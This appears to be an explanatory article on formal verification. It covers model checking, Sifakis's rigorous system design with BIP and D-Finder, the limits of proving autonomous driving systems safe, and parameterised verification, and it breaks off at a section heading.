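# Verifying open autonomous systems beyond model checking: Joseph Sifakis's rigorous system design and its limits

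## Model checking and what makes open autonomous systems different

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a computer system's design allows a particular kind of failure. An engineer supplies a model of the system and states a property that it should have. A program then searches every situation the model can reach for one that violates the property. Engineers apply the method to microchips, communication protocols, device drivers and control software. Edmund Clarke, E. Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis, who founded the field in the early 1980s, received the 2007 Turing Award for this work.

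Model checking depends on a model written before the system runs. Writing one is fairly easy for a circuit, whose parts stay where the designer put them. But a self-driving car encounters roads, weather and drivers that nobody described in advance, and a network of software agents may gain and lose members by the hour, so a proof based on an earlier model covers less of what such systems will do. Sifakis himself has turned to this problem. Engineers can also use tests, records from the road, checks during operation and inspection of how an agent reaches its decisions, but they disagree about how much trust in the system each of these justifies.

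### States, transitions and properties

A transition system describes everything a system can do. It consists of states, each a complete snapshot of the system at one moment, and transitions, which are single steps from one state to another. One state is the starting state. Each state is labelled with the simple facts that are true in it, such as "car 1 is in the junction". A run of the system is a sequence of transitions that begins at the starting state.

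Take two cars and a junction that only one of them may occupy. Each car is away from the junction (A), waiting at its edge (W) or inside it (J). Two letters give the state, car 1 first, so WJ means that car 1 waits while car 2 crosses. One car moves at a time, always in the order A, W, J and back to A, and a waiting car may enter only if the other car is not in the junction. Three conditions for each of two cars make nine pairs:

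| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| AA | WA, AW |
| WA | JA, WW |
| AW | AJ, WW |
| WW | JW, WJ |
| JA | AA, JW |
| AJ | AA, WJ |
| JW | AW |
| WJ | WA |
| JJ | AJ, JA (no state leads to JJ) |

A safety property is a statement that the system never reaches a given bad state, which here is JJ. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as a waiting car entering the junction. Both kinds matter, since two cars that never move satisfy the safety property.

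Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, a formal language for describing change over time. Its operator G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". In their joint Turing lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) give a formula stating that two processes never use the same resource at once. Applied to the junction, it becomes G ¬(J1 ∧ J2), which means that cars 1 and 2 are never both inside. The liveness property for car 1 is G (W1 ⇒ F J1), which means that whenever car 1 is waiting, it eventually enters.

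### How the search finds an error

To check the safety property, the program starts at AA and keeps a list of the states it has reached. AA leads to WA and AW. Those lead to JA, WW and AJ, which lead to JW and WJ. The next states of JW and WJ are already on the list, so the search stops with eight states, and JJ is not among them. This proves the property for every run of the model, including runs that never end, because the search has examined every reachable state.

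Now suppose that a programmer splits entry into two steps. A waiting car first checks that the junction is empty and then, a moment later, drives in. Each car gains a fourth condition, C, for "has checked and found the junction clear". There are now sixteen pairs, the search reaches all of them, and the shortest routes to JJ take six steps. One of them is

AA → WA → WW → CW → CC → JC → JJ.

In the counterexample, both cars arrive, both check while the junction is still empty, and both drive in. The program can recover this sequence because it records which state each new state came from, then follows these records back to the start. Clarke said in his part of the lecture that this feature is so valuable for debugging that some people use model checkers only for that.

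Liveness needs a different sort of counterexample, a loop, because no single state shows that a car will wait for ever. The original junction is safe but still has such a loop: WA → WW → WJ → WA. Car 2 repeatedly arrives, crosses and leaves while car 1 keeps waiting.

A model checker can establish this by working backwards. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France independently published the procedure. It starts with the set of states in which car 1 is inside the junction, JA and JW. It then adds any state whose next states are *all* in the set already, and repeats this until the set stops growing. In the original junction no state can be added, because WA may lead to WW, WW may lead to WJ, and WJ leads back to WA. WA therefore stays outside the set, which means car 1 can wait without ever entering.

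Letting the car that has waited longer go first fixes the problem. The state WW then splits in two, according to which car arrived earlier. If car 1 did, the only next state is JW, so this version of WW joins the set. WA joins next, then WJ, then the version of WW in which car 2 arrived first. Every state in which car 1 waits is now in the set, so the liveness property holds, assuming that a car that can move eventually does. The procedure must end because the set only grows and the model has finitely many states. In an improved version of Clarke and Emerson's algorithm, the running time is proportional to the size of the state graph times the length of the formula.

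### State explosion

The state graph can become too large to search. A system of *n* components with *m* states each can have up to *m*ⁿ combined states, so 20 components with 10 states each can have 10²⁰. A program that checked a billion states a second would take more than 3,000 years to check them all. Even the junction's state graph grows quickly, since each additional car triples the number of combinations. Clarke and colleagues consider it adequate to enumerate states one by one for systems of about a million states. They add that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid the problem in the worst case.

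In practice researchers have pushed the limit back a long way by exploiting regularities in particular kinds of system:

- Symbolic representation uses compact logical formulas to stand for whole sets of states, an idea of Kenneth McMillan's from 1987 that brought some systems with more than 10²⁰ states within reach, and later refinements raised the figure to more than 10¹²⁰.
- Partial-order reduction exploits the fact that independent events lead to the same state in either order, so that the program can skip many of the redundant orders.
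- Abstraction merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the property, which gives a smaller model to search.

If a property of all runs holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the detailed one. But a counterexample in the abstract model may be spurious, a path that exists only because merging states removed too much detail. The usual remedy is to check whether the counterexample also occurs in the detailed model and, if it doesn't, to refine the abstraction and search again.

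### From a finite model to a real system

In *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis* (Calude, 2019), Sifakis recalled defending his 1979 thesis, which contained his version of model checking. A jury member objected that there is no such thing as a finite-state program, and Sifakis conceded the point. He first applied the method to communication protocols, for which he could build good finite models, and his first tool could handle no more than 20,000 states. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Computer Sciences Professor Wins Highest Honor in the Field* (2008), Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis turned a theoretical technique into a highly effective way for hardware and software engineers to find errors in complex designs.

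The juror's objection never quite went away. A model checker proves properties of a model, and these carry over to the real system only if the model is faithful, meaning that whatever holds of the model also holds of the system. In his part of the 2009 lecture, Sifakis explained that engineers can fairly easily generate exact finite models of hardware from the design description, which probably explains the method's early success there. For software, they must first define the precise meaning of the programming language, which is hard for languages such as C or Java. For hardware and software together, he wrote, nobody knew how to build faithful models at the same level of detail as for either alone, largely because timing, memory and energy tie the two together. By then he had long since moved from verification to design. He told Calude that in the mid-1990s he had come to see verification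 on its own as "somehow hopeless" for complex systems. He developed rigorous system design as an alternative that aims to build properties in from the start.

### Open, adaptive and autonomous systems

A system is open if its designers cannot fix its environment, or the set of its members, in advance. It is adaptive if it changes its own behaviour in response to what it encounters. A system can have either property without the other, and neither requires much intelligence. For example, a server whose clients connect and disconnect is open even if every part of it follows fixed instructions. A video encoder does only one job, but it is adaptive if it adjusts to a varying load to avoid skipping frames.

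In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to reach several coordinated goals with its own resources and no human help, and to adjust as its environment changes. An agent is any component that observes its surroundings and acts on them. He divides autonomy into five functions, which can be illustrated by a self-driving car approaching the junction. *Perception* turns camera images and radar signals into facts, such as the distance and speed of a car on the left. *Reflection* uses these facts to build and update a model of the surroundings. *Goal management* chooses which goals to pursue at that moment, and may put avoiding a collision ahead of arriving on time. *Planning* works out a sequence of actions to achieve the chosen goals. *Self-adaptation* supervises the other four functions and, through learning and reasoning, can change the goals or how the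 agent manages them.

Sifakis calls a thermostat automated rather than autonomous because its environment is a room and a heater, its temperature reading requires no interpretation, and its whole decision process is a two-state machine that switches the heater on at one temperature and off at another.

A driverless metro train receives numerical data on the position and speed of its cars and the condition of its equipment. Engineers usually design the controller that keeps the train safe in advance, while the system computes other commands during the journey to adapt to the number of passengers and improve comfort. Engineers can therefore model and check the safety-critical part before the first train runs.

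For the self-driving car they have no such controller to check. Other road users appear and disappear, traffic rules are hard to state exactly, and the goals of different cars may conflict. Sifakis describes planning as a search through a graph of states, much like the junction table, in which the agent controls some steps and the environment controls the others. The agent looks for a part of the graph that contains no bad states, where the environment cannot force it out, and from which it can reach its target. If the graph is finite, an algorithm can compute all the successful plans beforehand. A car's environment is too large and changeable for this, so the autopilot, the software that drives the car, searches only a limited distance ahead. The autopilot has also just built the graph from its own sensor data, and no engineer has inspected it. Two cars at the same junction may even have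 different models of the scene.

The border between automated and autonomous is less sharp than these examples suggest. In 2018 Sifakis wrote that an autonomous agent uses at least one of the five functions, a definition that arguably includes the metro train. In the 2019 interview he was stricter, requiring many goals that may conflict, a complex physical environment, and cooperation with humans. By that definition, lifts and aircraft flight controllers are only automated. The difference matters little for verification, which depends on how much of the decision process exists before the system runs.

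The split between safety and liveness also has a counterpart in an agent's goals. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, which sets out his latest agent architecture, Sifakis (2026) separates invariant goals, such as never colliding, from transient goals, such as finishing a parking manoeuvre. An agent must pursue both kinds at once, and must respect invariant goals at all times, though it can drop a transient goal once it is complete.

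In 2018, Sifakis named three obstacles to model checking such an agent. The first is translating a high-level goal into requirements that a program can check on a model. "Only one car in the junction" is easy to write as a formula, but "give way where courtesy demands it" is not. The second is building a faithful model, an old problem that gets worse when the system includes machinery and a physical environment. The third is machine learning. He held that learned components do not lend themselves to behavioural models and that engineers have to treat them as black boxes, observable only through their inputs and outputs.

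A human mistake or a broken device can also lead to an incorrect process even though the software is verified, as *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out about enterprises. In the junction example, one driver who ignores the rule is enough to produce JJ. The proof remains valid, but it assumes that every driver obeys the rule.

### Verification and testing

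Engineers who have no faithful model of a system can still test it by running it. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) describes a general set-up in which a generator supplies test cases, the system responds to each, and an oracle, either a program or a human expert, decides whether the response satisfies a given property. Claiming that the system has the property means claiming that *every* possible test case would succeed, so one failure refutes the claim. Proving it by testing requires trying every case, which engineers can do for very few systems, namely those with no memory and a finite set of inputs, such as simple logic circuits.

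Verification can settle a claim about all runs of a model, whereas testing observes the system itself and can only refute such a claim or estimate how likely it is to hold. The higher the required reliability, the more testing an estimate needs. Sifakis takes fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as the standard for safety-critical tasks, and he argues that random testing cannot in practice demonstrate it. A simple calculation supports him. If failures occur at a constant rate, a tester needs about 300 million failure-free hours to have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. That would take one vehicle running day and night about 34,000 years, or a thousand vehicles 34 years.

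Test methods therefore select cases instead of drawing them at random, and they measure coverage, the share of the system's possible behaviour that the tests have exercised. Sifakis counts tests of a flight controller as conclusive evidence when a mathematical model guides the choice of cases, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same paper that testing can only falsify a safety property. The extra strength of this evidence presumably comes from the model, so it depends on how faithfully the model represents the system.

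Sifakis grants that an analyst could in theory derive a neural network's behaviour from its structure by following the input values through each layer. But he judges that the non-linear functions and the complexity of real networks make this impractical, leaving only testing. This is a judgement about the techniques of 2023, not a theorem, so better techniques could overturn it.

Some engineers respond by combining methods. *IDDMBSE* (2026), a proposal for engineering autonomous systems, joins model checking and theorem proving with experiments and monitoring during operation, on the grounds that formal models quickly lose fidelity, tests cannot guarantee the absence of faults, and monitoring alone cannot constrain a design. The junction example shows why one method does not replace another. A thousand test drives with the faulty software may pass without incident, because a collision requires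 both cars to check within the same brief interval. A model checker finds that collision among sixteen states and, after the repair, shows that it cannot occur in any run of the model. It cannot find a collision with a cyclist, because the model has no cyclist, but a test on a real road may well involve one.

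## Rigorous system design: guarantees built in during design

A model checker can find the fault in the junction software only after a programmer has introduced it. The programmer would have avoided the fault by starting from an entry mechanism already proven to admit one car at a time. Rigorous system design is Sifakis's attempt to make this kind of prevention a general method. The designer moves from requirements to a running system through a series of models, and each step preserves the properties already established. Sifakis set out the method in *Rigorous System Design* (Sifakis, 2013), a monograph that sums up more than ten years of research at Verimag, his laboratory in Grenoble.

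### The limits of checking afterwards

Sifakis uses the term "correctness-by-checking" for the usual practice of building a system, or a model of one, and then testing or verifying it against the requirements. He counts verification among the main breakthroughs in quality assurance, but argues that its weaknesses get worse when engineers move from a program to a whole system of software, hardware and surroundings.

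The first difficulty is the requirements. To prove even a seemingly exact rule, such as that all lift doors stay closed while the cabin moves, an engineer has to connect it with particular states of the system and with the signals that users send. The requirements must also be consistent, so that at least one system can meet them all, and complete enough to rule out unwanted behaviour. Sifakis knows of no technical criterion for completeness, and he warns that writing requirements may turn into "an endless game". Building a faithful model is no easier, because even for one node of a wireless sensor network, it requires understanding how the software, the drivers and the hardware affect one another.

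The size of the state graph is another obstacle. An obvious way to avoid it is to check the components separately with assume-guarantee contracts, which specify how each component must behave as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Sifakis judged that this approach had produced no significant breakthrough by 2013, because engineers must first split the requirement for the whole system into requirements for its parts. Mutual exclusion, for example, requires that two tasks never use a resource at the same time. No property of either task alone implies it, because it depends on how the tasks are coordinated.

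The V-model, a development process that engineering standards often recommend, has the same gap. Engineers break the requirements down, build the parts, and then assemble and test them. Unforeseen interactions appear during assembly, and the engineers have to redesign.

Some developers of large web systems do without such theory, instead showing different versions of a site to different groups of users and keeping whichever works best. Sifakis accepts this as a way to improve performance but rejects it for safety and security. A tiny change to a program can remove a safety property entirely, so developers cannot approach safety by small adjustments, the way engineers can make a bridge slightly stronger by using a slightly thicker beam.

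### Accountability and the four principles

Rigorous system design aims for accountability rather than a flawless system, which Sifakis considers unattainable. Accountability means that the designers can state which requirements the system satisfies and which it may not. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) divides this into two obligations. Designers must show that each choice serves a property implied by the requirements, and guarantee that properties established at one step still hold at later steps. For instance, an engineer who adds a lock to a program should be able to explain that two tasks must never write to the same memory at once, and to show that translation into machine code preserves the lock.

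Four principles are supposed to make this possible. *Separation of concerns* means that designers settle what the software should do before they work out how a particular machine will do it with limited time, memory and energy. The second stage can undermine the first in surprising ways. Suppose a processor finishes each job before it starts another, and always picks the most urgent job waiting. Job A starts at time 0 and takes at most 5 milliseconds. A long, non-urgent job arrives at 3 ms and needs 6 ms. An urgent job arrives at 4 ms, needs 2 ms and must finish by 8 ms. If A takes its full 5 ms, the urgent job runs next and finishes at 7 ms. If A takes only 3 ms, the processor starts the long job immediately, and the urgent job finishes at 11 ms, which is too late. Engineers call this a timing anomaly. A design that is safe at the longest execution times may be unsafe at shorter ones, so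 testing only the longest times is not enough.

*Component-based construction* means building from parts whose combined behaviour follows from known rules. Electrical engineers have a few predictable kinds of part, such as resistors and capacitors, but software components differ in almost every respect, including whether they run in step, how they exchange data and which of them is in control. Sifakis wants a single component model that designers can use to describe them all.

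*Semantic coherency* requires every language used in a project to have a precise translation into one common language. Otherwise, an engineer who verifies a property in one tool may have no reason to believe it holds in the next. For example, a program in Lustre, a language for control software, consists of blocks that all compute in step. The translation turns each block into a small automaton and adds two synchronisations, one that starts every block's cycle and one that ends it. The translated program keeps the original's structure, and its size grows only in proportion to the original's.

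*Correctness by construction* means obtaining a system's properties by building it with already proven rules. Designers reuse algorithms, protocols and coordination patterns along with their proofs. Sifakis still expects testing to be necessary, but mainly to check that the construction process works.

Two fields already worked much like this in 2013. Chip designers rely on standard architectures and automatic synthesis, and their chips had become almost four orders of magnitude more complex since Intel's 80386 processor without taking longer to develop. Engineers of flight and power-plant controllers use restricted languages whose timing they can predict. Sifakis warns against generalising too quickly from either field, because chips contain a few fairly similar kinds of component and the controllers are expensive to develop.

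### Two tasks and a lock in BIP

BIP, the language Sifakis's group used to put the principles into practice, is named after its three layers: behaviour, interaction and priority. Two tasks that share a resource, such as a printer, can illustrate all three.

The behaviour layer contains a small transition system for each component. The components here are two tasks and a lock. Both tasks start idle, and the lock starts free.

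| Component | Action | Change of state |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | begin1 | idle → using |
| Task 1 | end1 | using → idle |
| Task 2 | begin2 | idle → using |
| Task 2 | end2 | using → idle |
| Lock | take | free → taken |
| Lock | release | taken → free |

If nothing connected them, both tasks could use the printer at once. The interaction layer prevents this by joining actions that must happen together or not at all. The four interactions are begin1 with take, begin2 with take, end1 with release, and end2 with release. Task 2 cannot begin while task 1 is printing, because the lock is already taken and its take action is unavailable.

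Mutual exclusion can be proved without searching through the system's states. Let *u*₁ be 1 when task 1 is using the printer and 0 otherwise, define *u*₂ likewise for task 2, and let *t* be 1 when the lock is taken and 0 when it is free. At the start *u*₁ + *u*₂ = *t*, since all three are 0. Each begin-and-take interaction adds 1 to both sides, and each end-and-release interaction subtracts 1 from both, so the equation holds in every reachable state. Since *t* is never more than 1, the two tasks never print together. Such a condition, which every step preserves, is called an invariant.

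The same argument works for any number of tasks, whatever else they do, as long as their private steps don't affect the printer or the lock. Twenty tasks with ten internal states each have up to 10²⁰ combined states, far too many to search one by one, but the proof involves only forty interactions, two for each task.

Sifakis calls such a reusable solution an architecture. It consists of a set of interactions, with extra coordinating components where necessary. It gives any suitable collection of components a characteristic property, in this case mutual exclusion. It must also preserve the components' existing invariants and must not introduce a deadlock, a state in which no action is possible.

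Priorities determine which interaction happens when several are possible at the same moment. When both tasks are idle and the lock is free, either may begin. If begin1 has priority over begin2, task 1 goes first. This rule cannot break an invariant, because it only removes steps from the system's behaviour. It cannot cause a deadlock either, because it removes a step only when a preferred one is available. But if both tasks are always ready to print, task 1 goes first every time and task 2 waits for ever. This is the liveness failure of the car waiting at the junction, and the method has no general way to prevent it. Sifakis restricts the method to invariants and freedom from deadlock, and he considered preserving liveness through the design process far beyond the state of the art.

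Besides scheduling, priorities help coordinate components. In a broadcast, a sender should reach every receiver that is ready, without waiting for the others. A designer can define separate interactions for the sender alone and for the sender with each combination of one or more receivers, then give priority to the largest interaction possible. With strict synchronisation alone, the designer would need additional components to make that choice. Sifakis reports a theorem by his group that interactions and priorities together can express every form of coordination in a very general class, and that neither can do so alone.

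### Finding deadlocks from invariants

D-Finder, a tool from the same group, looks for deadlocks without building the combined state graph. It derives some invariants from each component separately and others from the interactions. Together these describe a set that includes every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. D-Finder then checks whether any state in this set is deadlocked.

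In the printer example, a task can begin printing only if it is idle and the lock is free, and it can finish only if it is printing and the lock is taken. The system would therefore be stuck in only two of its eight combinations of states: both tasks are printing while the lock is free, or both are idle while the lock is taken. The equation *u*₁ + *u*₂ = *t* rules out both, since it would become 2 = 0 in the first and 0 = 1 in the second, so the system has no deadlock. With twenty such tasks, there are still only two combinations in which the system would be stuck, and the corresponding equation rules out both.

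Adding a scanner with its own lock changes the result. Suppose each task needs both machines, but task 1 locks the printer first and task 2 locks the scanner first. Task 1 may then hold the printer and wait for the scanner while task 2 holds the scanner and waits for the printer, so neither can proceed. This state satisfies the invariants, because each taken lock has exactly one holder, so it remains a suspected deadlock. Here the deadlock is real, and the designer can remove it by making both tasks lock the printer first.

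A suspect can also be a false alarm, since the invariants may admit states that the system never reaches. To rule out such states, the tool computes increasingly strong invariants. If no suspects remain, the model has no reachable deadlock.

Sifakis reports that on standard benchmarks D-Finder can run exponentially faster than tools that search the whole state graph, such as the model checker NuSMV. He gives no system sizes or running times with this claim. Benchmarks of this kind often repeat one component many times, which suits the method, so the result is probably weaker evidence about large programs with an irregular structure. The group also made the tool incremental. When a designer adds an interaction, D-Finder checks whether the old invariants still hold and reuses what it can, so the designer can find a mistake at the step that introduced it.

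The two locks also illustrate a problem that the monograph leaves partly open. Each lock is a correct architecture and keeps the tasks free of deadlock by itself, but together they can deadlock. Sifakis and his colleagues defined an operation that combines two architectures into one with both properties, but it has no result when the combined constraints lead to deadlock. He hoped for a library of proven architectures that designers could combine, for example one for mutual exclusion with one for tolerating hardware faults, but he wrote that how to do this in general was an open problem.

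### From the model to running code

An interaction in BIP is a single indivisible step. Two computers on a network cannot perform an interaction in one step, so they must exchange messages, and the step becomes a sequence of start, receive, acknowledge and complete. Splitting a step is dangerous. The junction software failed because a programmer had split "enter if the junction is clear" into a check and a later entry.

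Proving the split correct for two components in isolation does not guarantee that it is safe inside a larger system. Sifakis gives an example in which a component can take part in either of two interactions, *a* and *b*, with different partners. In the original model, only *b* is possible at the start. In the message-passing version, the component may send the start message for *a* before it is clear whether *a* can be completed, and the system then blocks.

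BIP's tools handle this by generating extra layers. The original components send and receive messages, and a second layer finds the possible interactions and executes them. When two interactions compete for the same component, a third layer runs an algorithm to choose between them, for instance by passing a token round a ring. Sifakis says his group has proven these transformations correct. This provides the second half of accountability, because a safety property proven for the application model still holds for the distributed version as long as the hardware and network behave as modelled.

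### What designers must know beforehand

Even the printer proof depends on three things that a person had to supply: the requirement that the tasks must not overlap, a model in which each task reaches the printer only through its begin action, and an assumption about the environment, namely that nothing outside the model, such as a third program or a user connecting by cable, can reach the printer.

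In aviation, keeping such assumptions true takes a lot of effort. The standards Sifakis describes in 2018 allow around 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and certify an aircraft as a product that nobody may modify. Manufacturers therefore buy and store enough microprocessors for an expected fifty years of production. Critical design is so expensive that it is limited to systems of some hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and raising the reliability by some factor may increase the cost exponentially. Tesla, by contrast, was updating the software of cars already on the road about once a month.

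Self-driving cars make all three kinds of knowledge hard to obtain. Sifakis illustrates the difficulty with requirements using a list of 28 skills from California PATH, a transport research programme. They include keeping a safe distance from cyclists, making "appropriate right-of-way decisions" and responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. To verify any of these skills, engineers would have to translate it into statements about distances, speeds, events and the geometry of the scene, a problem he calls seemingly insurmountable. The problem is worse for learned components, because nobody starts with a specification of how a dog looks different from a cat.

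Faithful models are hard to obtain even without machine learning. To distribute software over several processor cores, engineers need to know the longest time each task can take. But this time depends on how long the task waits for others, which depends on the distribution they have yet to choose. Simple systems avoid this circular dependency. On most Airbus types, for example, the flight-control software runs directly on its own hardware.

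The environment causes the most trouble. In his other 2018 paper, on the architecture of autonomous systems, Sifakis says that designers of critical systems usually start by proving that the system meets its goals under normal conditions. They then list possible harmful events, add a mechanism for recovering from each, and reserve enough resources for the worst case. This has worked for small, centralised systems, but on the road the list grows explosively because the right response to an event depends on the circumstances.

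Sifakis's own example, though, can make the environment look quite manageable. It is a US Department of Transportation typology whose 37 broad kinds of pre-crash situation cover 99.4 per cent of all light-vehicle crashes, including those with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Sifakis replies that a single entry such as "vehicle failure" covers many cases, and that an engineer cannot plan the recovery without knowing which one has occurred. This seems right about recovery, but a proof might still cover a broad class of situations by making cautious assumptions about all of them. Sifakis himself says that the analysis would have to be symbolic and conservative, since no one can list the cases.

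### From "not at design time" to "virtually impossible"

Sifakis concluded in 2018 that engineers had to give up guaranteeing trustworthiness at design time and move part of the work to controllers that monitor the system and correct it during operation. He still wanted small systems to be verified where feasible, and he preferred designers to ensure predictable critical properties in advance and leave the uncertain ones to monitoring. Accountability then also helps with monitoring, because the designers' record of what they have proven shows what the monitors must watch.

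Formal modelling also continued with *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), which describes a simulator that executes a formal model of traffic while a monitor checks the resulting runs. But Li, Sifakis and colleagues take a harsher view of proof in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). They call it "virtually impossible" to validate driving systems with model-based techniques such as verification, because the vehicles and their environment are overwhelmingly complex and because driving systems unavoidably use AI components that engineers regard as black boxes. They conclude that testing is the only possible method of validation.

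In 2026 Sifakis extended the argument to AI systems in general. He writes that verification can prove the absence of defects in traditional systems but not in AI systems, and he predicts that the level of assurance familiar from critical systems will remain unattainable for them. His position on systems of many agents is less one-sided. Agents that are each safe may still deadlock together or keep acting without making progress, and such behaviour is difficult to analyse once the system exists. As in the 2013 monograph, he therefore wants designers to identify and prevent dangerous situations during design, and he thinks they could borrow a good deal from proven protocols for distributed computing.

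### What a partial proof is worth

Proof can still be useful even if nobody can prove that a whole vehicle is safe. In the printer example, suppose that a neural network inside task 1 decides when to print, and that no one understands how it decides. Mutual exclusion still holds, because the proof used only the fact that the task must take the lock. Freedom from deadlock is more fragile. If the network never finishes its job, the lock stays taken and task 2 can never print. An architecture can thus guarantee some safety properties even when its components cannot be analysed, but progress still depends on how those components behave.

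The testing method of Li and colleagues relies on a proof. Roads can connect in endless combinations, so testing every possible journey would never end. The researchers instead test one vehicle in three kinds of situation: following a road, merging and crossing. They justify this by citing a theorem from earlier work that safe and legal driving in each successive situation guarantees safe and legal driving along the whole route. Without such a result, they could draw no definite conclusion about a journey from a thousand successful crossings. Calling testing the only possible method obscures the proof's role in extending results from single situations to whole routes.

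Li and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots in a simulator, and the defects they found also support building in guarantees during design. The accidents came mainly from overestimating what the vehicle could do as it changed from approaching a junction carefully to trying to cross it. Whether a car can clear a junction in time depends on speed, distance and acceleration, which a designer can reason about in advance. However, the simulator gives the autopilots a scene that is already interpreted, so the tests could hardly have revealed errors in recognising a pedestrian.

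Sifakis's pessimism is more convincing where there is no lock. A program that must call the lock to reach the printer cannot bypass it, but a car can enter a junction without permission. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis distinguishes physical constraints, which an agent cannot violate, from norms, which it can. A concrete barrier is a physical constraint, while a red light is a norm. An architecture can guarantee mutual exclusion at a junction only if something physically controls entry or someone shows that every car obeys the rule. The second option depends on the cars' perception and decisions, which are the parts that are hard to prove correct.

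The value of a partial proof therefore depends on how many of the dangers the verified mechanism controls. It could be high in a warehouse where robots cannot move without a central controller's permission, and lower on a public road. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) makes the related complaint that several approaches to driving announced as "the solution" leave crucial parts of the problem open. It responds by formalising the problem and repeating development and validation in cycles, so that the first model can be revised.

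Some of the obstacles to proof come only from the labour involved, which AI may reduce. AI systems have begun to write formal proofs for proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof. Engineers do not need to trust the AI system, because the proof assistant rejects faulty proofs. If AI systems can write proofs cheaply and reliably for ordinary software, engineers could apply critical design to programs much larger than the few hundred thousand lines that Sifakis gives as its limit. They could also re-prove the properties of a car's control code after each monthly update, which would weaken his objection to software that keeps changing.

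Even when proofs take less work to produce, they still need a requirement and a model. A machine could easily discover the equation *u*₁ + *u*₂ = *t*, but the theorem is useful only if, in the real system, the tasks must not overlap and have no other route to the printer. An AI system can also draft requirements and models. The proof checker will then confirm that the conclusion follows from the draft, but not that the draft accurately describes real conditions, such as those on the road.

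## Proofs about systems whose parts join, leave and reconnect

The printer proof works for any number of tasks, but it assumes that the tasks and their connections to the lock stay the same while the system runs. In open systems, the parts and their connections often change. A manufacturer may not know how many machines a customer will connect to a network, even if the number never changes after installation. In a data centre, the number does change, because machines are replaced while the others keep working. On a motorway, the same cars may form a platoon, a closely spaced group that follows a leader, then split up and regroup behind different leaders, which changes their connections.

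If the number of components is unknown, the proof must cover infinitely many systems, each of them finite. If the number changes, the proof must also show that the property still holds when components join or leave. If connections change, it must also show that every new arrangement keeps the structure on which the rest of the proof relies. Ahrens, Bozga and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning about Reconfigurations of Distributed Systems*, call reconfiguration an important source of bugs and cite a Google cloud failure that it caused.

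### Why no algorithm can check every size

A model checker can examine a system with two components, then three, then four, until the state graph becomes too large. Parameterised verification is the problem of determining whether a property holds for *every* number of components. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that this problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every such family of systems.

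The reason is that a row of simple components can imitate a computer. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, following a finite list of instructions. Each component can stand for one cell. Its state records the symbol in the cell, whether the head is there and, if so, which instruction comes next. Interactions between neighbours move the head. Each component has finitely many states, and *n* of them can reproduce the machine's computation as long as it needs no more than *n* cells. If the head reaches the end of the row, the system stops.

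Suppose the safety property is that no component ever enters the state "halted". If the machine halts, it has used only finitely many cells, say 500, so a row of 500 components violates the property. If the machine never halts, no row violates it. An algorithm that could check the property for all sizes could therefore tell whether any given program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Checking one size after another will find a violation if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends.

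People can still prove properties of particular families, as the printer example shows, and algorithms exist for some restricted classes. Bozga, Esparza and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Invariants for the Verification of Systems with Parameterized Architectures*, list several:

- Some restrictions limit the network's shape and how its components communicate. Early results cover components that interact in pairs and form either a ring or a clique, in which any component may interact with any other. Components in a clique have no positions, so an algorithm only has to count how many are in each state. The results for rings also depend on limiting what neighbours can tell each other, because a ring whose members can pass symbols along could imitate the tape.
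- A cut-off is a number *c* such that a system that is correct for every size up to *c* is correct for all sizes. An engineer can then run an ordinary model checker up to *c*, but in most of this work a person first has to prove that the cut-off is valid.
- In a well-structured system, a larger state can do whatever a smaller one can. An algorithm can then search backwards from the smallest bad states, and the way the states are ordered guarantees that the search ends.

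### Invariants for any number of components

Another method is automatic but sometimes fails to reach an answer. In *Structural Invariants for Parametric Verification of Systems with Almost Linear Architectures*, Bozga, Iosif and Sifakis (2019) derive invariants from the formula that describes the interactions, without exploring any states. The 2020 paper, which Sifakis co-wrote, extends this approach to trees.

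A textbook problem shows what such an invariant looks like. Some philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher is waiting or eating, and each fork is free or busy. A philosopher picks up the forks on both sides in one step, eats, and then puts both down in one step.

Three statements describe the state of each fork: it is free, the philosopher to its left is eating, and the philosopher to its right is eating. At the start everyone is waiting, so only the first is true. When a neighbour picks up the fork, the first statement becomes false and one of the others becomes true. Putting the fork down reverses this, and no other step affects the three statements, so exactly one of them is always true.

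This is enough to rule out deadlock for any number of philosophers, because some step is always possible. If a philosopher is eating, both of their forks are busy and can go back on the table. If nobody is eating, every fork is free and anyone can start.

The method finds such sets of statements automatically. It also uses a weaker kind called a trap, a set in which, once any statement is true, at least one remains true. An existing tool, MONA, then checks for systems of all sizes at once whether a bad state could satisfy the invariants. Engineers still have to supply the component models, the interaction formula and the property.

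Bozga and colleagues tried a prototype on 26 models, including mutual exclusion algorithms and protocols that keep processor caches consistent. It proved freedom from deadlock for 22 of them. It also proved mutual exclusion for 6 of the 10 models where they checked it, and 21 of 28 consistency properties for the cache protocols. Most checks took less than a second, but MONA timed out on two models. The other failures occurred because the invariants were too weak, so those failures may be false alarms like D-Finder's. Since the general problem is undecidable, better invariants can reduce failures but never eliminate them. The models are small textbook examples, so these success rates may not apply to industrial designs.

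In *Verifying Safety Properties of Inductively Defined Parameterized Systems*, Bozga and Iosif (2020) extend the approach to networks defined by recursive rules. A chain, for example, is either one component or a component connected to a shorter chain. They too prove deadlock freedom for several models.

### Motifs, maps and deployment in DR-BIP

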